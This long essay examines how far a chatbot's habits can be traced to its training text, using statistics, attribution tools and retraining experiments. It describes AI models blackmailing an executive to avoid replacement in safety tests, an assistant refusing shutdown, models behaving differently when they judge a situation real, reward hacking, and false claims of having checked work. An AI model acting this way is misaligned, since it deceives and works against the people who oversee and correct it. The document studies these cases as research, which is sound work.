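The address in Claude's claim that it had signed a contract in person almost certainly came from the training text, but it doesn't reveal why Claude made the claim. Whatever the cause, Claude needed an address to complete the story, and it had learned its addresses from text. "Our ancestors" is less entertaining but better evidence, because the phrase itself is the behavior in question.

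A habit may have been rewarded even if no reward for it is evident. In the goblin case, OpenAI's staff did not know that they were rewarding creature metaphors until they looked. A reward for convincing answers might likewise have encouraged o3 to claim that it had checked its work, though not to claim that it owned a laptop. Post-training can also include example answers written by people, as OpenAI says its own does, and any of those people might have written "our ancestors". Developers could check whether the phrase was already common in the model's output before post-training or became common during it.

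### The habits nobody explains

People tried to explain all of these habits because they were strange. When a chatbot works as hard on Friday afternoon as on Tuesday morning, nobody reports it. Yet people write a great deal about slow Fridays, and if a chatbot had slacked off then, someone would have cited that text as the explanation. Chatbots also rarely ask to be paid or say they have to leave. Someone who credits the training text when a chatbot shows a human habit should also count the many human habits that chatbots don't show.

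Suppose 200 human habits could plausibly carry over from the training text and chatbots show ten of them. Someone who hears only about those ten will think that explanations from training text always succeed, when they succeed only 5% of the time. Selective attention also affects accounts of alarming behavior. Blackmail in safety tests and emergent misalignment attract far more commentary than tests in which nothing alarming happens.

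Selection can distort the tests as well. If twenty people each compare two months and the month makes no difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a p-value below 0.05. Anyone who gets such a result is the most likely to post about it. Lynch's p-value was far too small for selection to explain, but weaker results often circulate just as widely.

The cases that developers have solved are also a biased sample. For both the flattery and the goblins, OpenAI investigated its own training and blamed a reward. Developers choose the rewards and can compare how they score different replies, but tracing a habit to particular documents in the pretraining corpus is much harder. Developers will therefore probably find a larger share of the causes in post-training than of those in the corpus, even if the two are equally common.

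## Searching the training text for precedents

People who trace a chatbot's habit to its training text usually point to an example of the habit there, but such examples are nearly always available. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of one open model, OLMo 2 32B, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Even if only one document in a hundred million contains a certain kind of passage, that data should include about 32 examples.

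The searcher also decides what counts as an example, which is how people traced Gemini's "I am a disgrace" to both programmers and robots. Because searchers start from the reply, they look where similar text is likely to be. People who read about Gemini's outburst, for example, had no reason to look for examples of programmers who stayed cheerful.

### The Bible code

A dispute from the 1990s shows how much a searcher can achieve with this freedom. In 1994, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden information about rabbis who lived thousands of years later. They searched for words spelled by equally spaced letters (letters n, n + d, n + 2d and so on) and claimed that the names of famous rabbis appeared unusually close to their dates of birth or death. They compared the true dates with dates shuffled among the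 rabbis and estimated the probability of so close a match arising by chance at 1 in 60,000.

The journalist Michael Drosnin, who wrote a bestseller about the idea, told *Newsweek* that he would believe his critics when they found a prime minister's assassination encoded in *Moby Dick*. In *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!*, McKay (1997) found Indira Gandhi's there, along with those of Abraham Lincoln, John F. Kennedy and Yitzhak Rabin. McKay explained that such patterns look amazing because the number of things to look for, and of places to look, is "much greater than you imagine".

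Drosnin had no rules for what counted as a message, but the 1994 paper had a statistical test and so needed a more careful answer. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) found that the room for choice lay mainly in the list of names. Famous rabbis have many spellings, nicknames and acronyms, and the 1994 list included fewer than half of these. McKay's team made a rival list that kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29. With the new list, the effect vanished from Genesis and appeared in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, at odds of one in a million. A Bible scholar who compared the two lists saw "no essential difference" between them.

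The original team had also used only three of at least eight ways to write a Hebrew date. Each of the three gave a strong result for at least one of the team's two lists of rabbis, and none of the other five did. The team's defenders later cited rules that justified the choice of names, but most of these rules first appeared nine or ten years after the lists.

To see what an independent searcher would get, McKay and colleagues asked the historian Simcha Emanuel to list names for the same 32 rabbis without looking at the original list. About 23% of the shuffled dates then did at least as well as the true ones. For 26 new rabbis, the figure was 40%. In a third attempt it was 25%, but it fell to 1.7% after the team pointed out how his names differed in style from those on the original list and Emanuel revised them. The 1.7% is still unremarkable because it was the best of four measures, but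 the drop shows how much a result can change when someone who knows the original list makes suggestions.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a language model does learn from its training text. An explanation based on that text therefore starts out far more plausible than a Bible code. But that plausibility comes from what we know about how developers train models, not from any precedent a searcher finds.

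### Invented behaviors as controls

The way to measure how much a precedent is worth is to search for precedents of things that chatbots don't do. Suppose researchers collect 50 odd behaviors that users have really observed. They then invent 50 more, such as a chatbot that asks the user to speak up or won't answer until after lunch. Searchers find precedents for 48 of the real behaviors and 47 of the invented ones, with some help from phone transcripts and office chat logs. The likelihood ratio is

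(48/50) / (47/50) = 0.96 / 0.94 ≈ 1.02.

Learning that a behavior has a precedent should therefore raise the odds that chatbots really show it by only about 2%. Multiplying the odds by ten would take about 110 independent pieces of evidence this weak. Even the 2% comes from a single extra behavior, which could easily be due to chance.

A stricter definition of a precedent might do better, as in this hypothetical example:

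| What counts as a precedent | Real behaviors | Invented behaviors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone does something similar anywhere in the corpus | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 1.02 |
| Writers do the same thing in at least 1% of documents with a matching context | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 4 |

The strict rule yields fewer precedents, but each is stronger evidence. Even so, a ratio of 4 would show only that chatbots tend to do what people often write, not that the corpus caused this, because developers may reward the same things. Politeness, for example, is common in human text and also popular with the people who rate a chatbot's replies.

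The strict rule also measures how often a behavior follows in matching text, which is what the continuation claim is about. Suppose the corpus contains two million threads in which one fix after another fails, and the writer despairs in 10,000 of them. Despair then has 10,000 precedents but follows in only 0.5% of the matching threads, so it is not a probable continuation.

For a fair comparison, the searchers must not know which behaviors are real, because they might look harder for precedents for those. The rule for what counts as similar also has to be fixed before the search begins, or the searchers can stretch it until something fits, as happened with the rabbis' names. The invented behaviors should be as specific and strange as the real ones. One way to do this is to alter a real behavior, for example by changing "tells people to go to bed" to "tells people to eat breakfast". Researchers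 should then test the chatbot to check that it doesn't also tell people to eat breakfast.

McKay and colleagues used another check that would work here. They made many small, arbitrary changes to the 1994 method and found that nearly all of them weakened the result, which they took as strong evidence that the original choices had somehow been tuned to the outcome. If slightly rewording the similarity rule makes the gap between real and invented behaviors disappear, there is reason to suspect that the rule was tuned in the same way.

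### Counting exact matches

Software can count exact phrases in the training text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens of text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last, which typically takes less than 20 milliseconds.

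The same index can estimate which token comes next. The program takes the longest stretch of text s at the end of the context x that also appears in the corpus, and calculates

P(w | x) = count(s followed by w) / count(s),

where w is a possible next token. This is almost a literal measurement of how the corpus continues a context. The trouble is that s is usually short. In tests with human documents that were not in a corpus of 360 billion tokens, its median length was six tokens. For a long coding session, the estimate would depend on the last few words and ignore all the failed fixes before them.

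New human writing routinely matches the corpus for six tokens at a time, so finding the four words "I am a disgrace" there would mean little. Models that always chose the most probable token matched the corpus over longer stretches than human writers did, so a long match may partly reflect the sampling method.

OLMoTrace uses an extended version of infini-gram to search everything an OLMo model was trained on for pieces of its reply. It works in five steps:

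1. Find the longest spans of the reply that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most unusual spans, judged by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average in one test, it keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span.
4. Merge overlapping spans and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the conversation.

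OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to search OLMo's training text for phrases from a response. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. The tool also searches post-training data, where it found a calculation from the model's answer to a math competition problem. This could help explain a model's odd habits, because a phrase that is common in the post-training data but rare in the pretraining corpus would suggest that the habit came from post-training rather than pretraining.

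Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the reply. The tool selects unusual phrases and ranks the most relevant documents first, so it can find convincing-looking precedents for many replies that the corpus did not cause. An easy control would be to run the tool on replies written by people, or by a model trained on different text, and see whether the matches look any worse.

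A missing match is not conclusive either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code and then searched for its source. OLMoTrace did well on very short passages but poorly on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. The search would also miss an idea from the training text if the model had reworded it.

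### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions come closer to the question of cause. They estimate how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a document. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so the method uses calculus instead. Let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers, f(θ) for the log probability of a reply, and L(z, θ) for the network's prediction error on document z. The influence of z on the reply is

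−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇f is the direction of change in θ that raises the reply's probability fastest, and −∇L is the direction in which training on the document z moves θ. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply each change would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The score is high when training on the document would make the reply more likely. A score of 1 means one more copy of the document would multiply the reply's probability by e, or about 2.7.

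In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In their best-known example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it enjoys "living and learning". For the largest model, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply.

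Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating its training text at an abstract level, although they called their evidence against sophisticated planning weak. No single passage had much effect. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 would raise the reply's probability by about a tenth. At most, Hal was one of a great many passages that each made the refusal slightly more likely.

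Hindsight can affect this method too. Hal is an obvious match, but a reader who already knows that the assistant refused to be shut down could connect many passages to survival, including one about a man in a desert. Crowdworkers judged most of the top passages relevant, but they saw each passage beside the reply and had to interpret the connection. A blind test would mix top passages for several replies with random ones and ask workers to match passages to replies.

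The assistant that refused was also a larger, post-trained model, while the scores came from smaller pretrained ones. The researchers scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They point out that their results concern why the model could already produce the refusal before post-training, not why the assistant gave that response over others.

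Later work tested whether influence functions find the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. The approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used recovered 70% of the right documents when each fact came from a single document, and 45% when each came from 50. Decoys phrased like the test questions made its results worse, while a simple keyword search did well throughout.

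This is a problem for corpus explanations because they usually concern things that many thousands of documents repeat. But Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. Several methods recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents when they used a different measure of prediction error and counted only the most influential tokens in each document.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by retraining small models in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence they could identify that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked that a model trained without those sentences failed where one trained on the full text succeeded. Then they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

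They also subtracted each example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. The shutdown case needs a similar comparison between the refusal and a reply in which the assistant consents. If the passage about Hal makes both replies more likely, the model may have learned from it to talk about shutdown but not to refuse it.

Influence scores can guide changes to training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on high-scoring examples produced more emergent misalignment than fine-tuning on low-scoring ones. But the researchers could not convincingly explain why the high-scoring examples were so harmful, and the top examples differed from model to model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

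The choice of method raises the same problem as the rabbis' names. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. People in good faith could do the same without noticing, so they should name the method before they see any results.

### Sampling the base model

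Researchers can test the continuation claim without knowing which documents mattered. A base model learns probabilities from its corpus and can respond to a whole coding session even if that session never appeared there. Its samples therefore give the most direct practical estimate of P(B | C, x), the probability of a class of replies B in context x, given the corpus C.

Researchers first write down which replies belong to B. They then present the context to the base model as a transcript and sample at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. Graders who don't know the hypothesis count the replies in B. Trying several transcript formats helps, because the model may continue one as a support log and another as a short story. If the true rate is 2%, 1,000 samples will usually give an estimate within one percentage point. If none of 200 samples is in B, the researchers can be 95% confident that the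 rate is below about 1.5%.

Comparing real behaviors with invented ones is useful here too. If a base model tells people to eat breakfast as often as it tells them to go to bed, the corpus doesn't explain why the chatbot built on it does only the second. Sampling can't identify the documents behind a behavior, but it can show that a behavior with many precedents is still an unlikely continuation, as Soligo and colleagues found for despair in Gemma's base model.

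### How far post-training moves a model from human behavior

A rate measured in human text applies to a chatbot only if post-training has left that rate roughly unchanged. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They used the log score to grade the probability each model gave to what a participant actually did. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted participants' responses better than its post-trained version did.

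The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. But the difference is growing. For instruction-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

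One possible reason is that post-training makes a model more certain of its answers, so it misses the variety in human behavior. Binz and colleagues also found that the model's top choice matched the human response less often after post-training, which greater certainty alone would not explain. They suggest that training for correct answers may remove human biases that the base model had learned. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

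The researchers also added details such as the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt, but predictions of individual responses barely changed. This gives reason to doubt that a short description of a persona can predict a particular reply. However, further training need not make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from earlier experiments, predicted people better than its base model did even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations.

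These averages come from laboratory tasks and can't be used to correct the rate of any particular behavior. For example, post-training made despair more common in Gemma, but not in Qwen or OLMo. Human text is thus a reasonable source of base rates for a base model but a weaker one for a chatbot, and the trend in Qwen suggests that it is getting weaker. Anyone applying a human base rate to a chatbot should first predict how much post-training raised or lowered that rate, then measure the base model and the chatbot in the same context.

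## Testing the claim by changing the training text

Sampling a base model can't identify the documents behind a behavior, and influence functions only estimate their effects. The direct test is to change the text, train the model again and measure the behavior. Suppose someone blames a set of documents D for a behavior B. Let C be the full corpus, and let C′ be the same corpus with an equal amount of other text in place of D. If the post-training T and the context x stay the same, the effect of D is

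P(B | C, T, x) − P(B | C′, T, x).

If the documents cause the behavior, this difference should be clearly above zero. People can choose D after seeing the behavior, but their choice doesn't determine what the retrained model will do, so the test can still show that they chose wrongly.

The comparison needs controls, because removing any text can change a model. In one test in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on an ordinary dataset raised its misalignment score by 0.13. The increase was 0.09 when the researchers filtered out the examples their method flagged as risky, and 0.21 when they removed a random half of the dataset. The random cut moved the score twice as far as the targeted one, and in the opposite direction. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to the content of the removed text.

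If removing the suspected text doesn't change the behavior, the cause may still be in the corpus. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training data that a model generated after researchers had prompted it to act as a harmful agent. Removing the harmful actions from the data did not remove the misalignment that the data caused. The remaining data may still have conveyed the tendency through the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it used them, though the paper doesn't establish which. A failed removal is therefore evidence against the claim that the suspected text caused the behavior, but much weaker evidence against the claim that something in the corpus did.

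### The blackmail test

The best-known corpus explanation of this kind concerns blackmail. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model deliberately chooses a harmful action, without being asked, to pursue a goal or avoid replacement.

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that reads and sends email at a fictional company. Its instructions give it the primary goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement, and that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers deliberately made the legitimate options look hopeless by including emails that imply that colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind and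 that the chief executive cannot be reached.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. But the rate was 15% for GPT-4o, 9% for Qwen3-235B and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside tests.

Developers train on much of the same web text, including stories about rogue AIs, so those stories can't explain by themselves why one model blackmails almost every time and another never does. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick are both large, so the difference is probably not that one was too weak to notice its opportunity.

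The main rival explanation is that the models were pursuing goals. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the behavior is best understood through the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for a goal-seeking agent. It quotes GPT-4.5's private reasoning, which called the planned shutdown an "existential threat" and the affair a source of leverage. The models did not blackmail anyone when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, but both explanations predict this, since an AI in a story also has little reason to rebel if nobody threatens it.

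In another, more informative experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude to judge whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. If it blackmailed people because it was continuing what looked like fiction, one might expect it to misbehave more often when it said it was in a test. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, though, because a model that recognizes a safety test has a separate reason to behave well.

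### Three hypotheses about the cause

Anthropic returned to the question on May 8, 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three hypotheses about why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail:

- **Accidental encouragement:** the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had somehow rewarded such behavior.
- **Bad generalization:** Claude had picked up the behavior from other parts of its post-training, such as training to improve its capabilities.
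- **Reversion to pretraining:** safety training had not covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the blackmail results largely from reversion to pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with access to email. On their account, Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do.

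The researchers' first piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model partly dropped that character when given another name. But the researchers measured the effect in a test about sabotaging cancer research, not in the blackmail test, and the rate of misbehavior was still quite high under the name Claude. The result also doesn't show where the model learned how the other characters behave.

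The next experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents that resemble pretraining text. The researchers gave a model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and had it write fictional stories about AIs that behave as the constitution describes. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on general chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

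A larger set of documents had a larger effect. It combined generated blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs, and it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. This trend is good evidence that the documents lowered the rate, although the smaller sets also differed slightly in content.

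To test the other two hypotheses, Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model. The rate of agentic misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off. In a thread on X that Futurism quoted, the company said its post-training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

That counts against accidental encouragement, but it hardly tests bad generalization. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, says the smaller run focused on alignment data. If Claude had learned ruthlessness from rewards for finishing coding tasks, a run without those tasks would not reveal it. The shorter account merges the two hypotheses about post-training into one, which makes it harder to see that the run hardly tests one of them.

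The 65% starting rate is better evidence for reversion to pretraining, because that model had only light training on chat transcripts after pretraining. However, at least some of the transcripts came from Anthropic's production training, so they may have carried over habits from an already post-trained model. Running the blackmail scenario, written as a document, on the base model would avoid this problem.

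### What the good stories can't show

Even if Claude did revert to behavior learned in pretraining, stories about evil AI may not have been the cause. The pretraining corpus also contains thrillers, court reports and advice columns in which people use affairs as leverage.

Suppose stories about evil AI are nearly the whole cause, so that removing them would cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 5%. Or suppose the model learned to blackmail from text about people, and removing the AI stories would leave the rate at 63%. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens about an AI that behaves well could lower the rate to 19% in either case, because it teaches the model how this particular character behaves. If the drop is about equally likely under both accounts, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

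Other kinds of training reduced the behavior too. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations only lowered this to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%. This last result doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because the internet contains too little good advice, since a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

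Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of their later stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The experiment with 14 million tokens compared stories with no stories, so it also can't show whether it mattered that the stories were about AIs, and stories about honest accountants, for example, might have helped too.

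Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on the blackmail test. These scores don't establish what caused earlier models to blackmail. The company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios much like the test, which could explain their scores whatever the original cause was.

Some news coverage stated the claim more confidently than Anthropic had. The technical post says that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AIs from science fiction. On X, Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026) kept "believe" in the article but left it out of the headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about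 evil AI* (2026) said that Anthropic had "traced" the behavior to science fiction. The article called that explanation true but said it was "harder to say" whether it was complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the words "most likely".

Kutasov and colleagues added text and changed the post-training. They did not pretrain a model without the suspected stories, nor did they follow the blackmail back to particular documents, though the word "traced" suggests that someone did.

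### Removing text about AI from pretraining

Cameron Tice and colleagues had already run an experiment closer to the one needed to test the claim. *Alignment Pretraining* describes four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents about AI with other documents from the same corpus. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

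The researchers then asked each model to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The generated documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, before and after the same post-training.

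| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, matching scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training, matching | After post-training, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The post-trained figures are for models given the prompt "You are an AI assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were lower but their order was the same.

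Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 percentage points in the matching scenarios and 18 in the others. A gap of 10 to 13 points remained after post-training. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary web text about AI makes models behave worse, and Anthropic's experiments contain nothing comparable. Confusion from a lack of information about AI can't by itself explain the improvement, because it would have pushed the rate toward the 50% expected from random answers.

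However, the filter was too broad to single out science fiction. It removed documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models as well as HAL 9000 or Skynet, and it flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The researchers' examples of removed text include a news report about military ethics and part of a podcast. The harmful influence could therefore have come from novels, news or research on AI safety. Even without most of this text, the model chose the harmful action in 22–31% of cases, so much of the tendency came from somewhere else.

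The results for the models trained on extra documents are harder to explain. Adding more text about misbehaving AIs made the base model choose the harmful action more often in the matching scenarios, by six points, but had no such effect in the others. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing the harmful action 27% of the time compared with 41%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct.

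That may be right, but it shows how hindsight bias can return after an intervention. If the model had remained worse, people would have taken the result as proof that stories about evil AI cause bad behavior. The researchers did find a lasting increase in harmful choices when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining. The base models then chose the harmful action in 67–74% of the matching scenarios, and the post-trained models did so in about 47%. The effect of a document apparently depends on when it appears in training as well as on its content.

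The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover and survived further training on more than 700 million tokens of coding and multiple-choice data. The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These novels had much less effect than documents that directly described how AIs act in high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest this may be because novels spend most of their words on other things, or because a small model can't generalize from such gentle plots. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that fiction is an especially powerful source of a model's expectations.

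Each condition had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000. The error bars cover variation in how the questions were worded, but not variation between repeated training runs of the same model. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than planning blackmail from a pile of emails, a task that models of this size can't do. The experiment supports a general claim about text and AI behavior better than it supports Anthropic's claim about Claude.

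The study also found a limit to the influence of text about AI. All four models still developed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, and no pretraining condition consistently reduced it. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" to a hypothetical ruler of the world.

A later attempt to prevent emergent misalignment with documents also failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a task) as helpful because it exposes those flaws. This was meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned in general if it later learned to cheat.

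### When documents about bad AIs reduce blackmail

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a much more capable model. In midtraining, developers train a model on selected text after the main part of pretraining and before post-training. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, but gave them no safety training that might have hidden the effects of the documents.

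As expected, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best on the original multiple-choice questions and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did worst, although the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three models had about the same average score.

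One of the conversational tests was a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did best, as the corpus explanation predicts. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did substantially better than the one trained on neither. If text about bad AIs is the source of blackmail, adding more of it should have made blackmail more common.

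OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Another possibility is that they taught the model to recognize safety tests. Unlike pulp science fiction, many of the documents are mock research papers and news reports that discuss an AI's choice at length, so the result doesn't show that stories like *The Terminator* are harmless as training text. It does suggest that examples of AIs behaving badly can make a model behave better, and that part of the improvement from Anthropic's stories about good AIs may have had little to do with the AIs being good.

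### How easily later training overrides the text

Experiments with invented rules can separate the effect of documents from the effect of what a model already knows. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made up a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers trained copies of a model with about 110 billion parameters on about 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned all the copies on the same 8,192 examples. In every example, the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was right.

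The researchers then tested cases where the motives conflicted. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. Only the documents differed, so they must have caused the difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

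Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favored the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. When asked, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A model's statements about its values may therefore reflect the documents it was trained on even when its actions no longer do.

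The first result shows that Anthropic's preferred mechanism for the blackmail is possible, since expectations learned from documents can determine what a model does when post-training leaves the question open. But if 164 examples can reverse the effect of 190 million tokens, a small and unnoticed part of Claude's post-training could also have encouraged ruthlessness. Ruling that out would require checking the whole training mix, including the parts unrelated to safety.

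Results on timing are also mixed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models trained on ordinary documents that had short comments by a well-behaved AI persona inserted in them. All the models were trained on exactly the same text, but some saw the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end. After post-training, the models that saw the comments from the start chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a small model and 19 for a larger one trained on more text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, documents added late usually changed the base models more.

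The same study included a model that did not learn from the documents a classifier had rated harmful, which made up 5.5% of the text. Like the ordinary model, it gave the highest priority to learning and creativity, while the models trained with the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first. Removing harmful text therefore did not have the same effect as adding the comments. However, the filter targeted all kinds of harmful content, so this result does not test the effect of stories about evil AI specifically.

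A fairly cheap experiment could narrow down the explanation for blackmail. Researchers could train copies of one base model on equal amounts of four kinds of stories: AIs behaving well under threat, AIs behaving badly under threat, people behaving well under threat, and people facing no threat. They would then give each copy the same chat training and the blackmail test. If the model's expectations about AIs are the cause, the stories about bad AIs should make blackmail more common, and the stories about good people should make little difference. If any example of restraint helps, stories about good people should reduce blackmail almost as much as stories about good AIs. If all four kinds reduce blackmail, their content probably matters less than Anthropic supposed. Measuring what the original science fiction contributed would still require pretraining a model without it, and that model would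 have to be capable enough to attempt blackmail.

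## Predictions written down before the result

Testing a corpus explanation by pretraining a capable model without certain stories would be very expensive. It is cheaper to work out what the explanation implies about something nobody has measured, write the prediction down, and then measure it. The clearest example is about simple puzzles rather than a chatbot's character.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what to expect from a system whose main training is to predict the next word of internet text. They made three predictions about tasks that have only one right answer:

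- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder.
- Models will do better when the right answer is probable as text.
- The probability of the question will matter too, but less than that of the answer.

### Why probability could matter when only one answer is right

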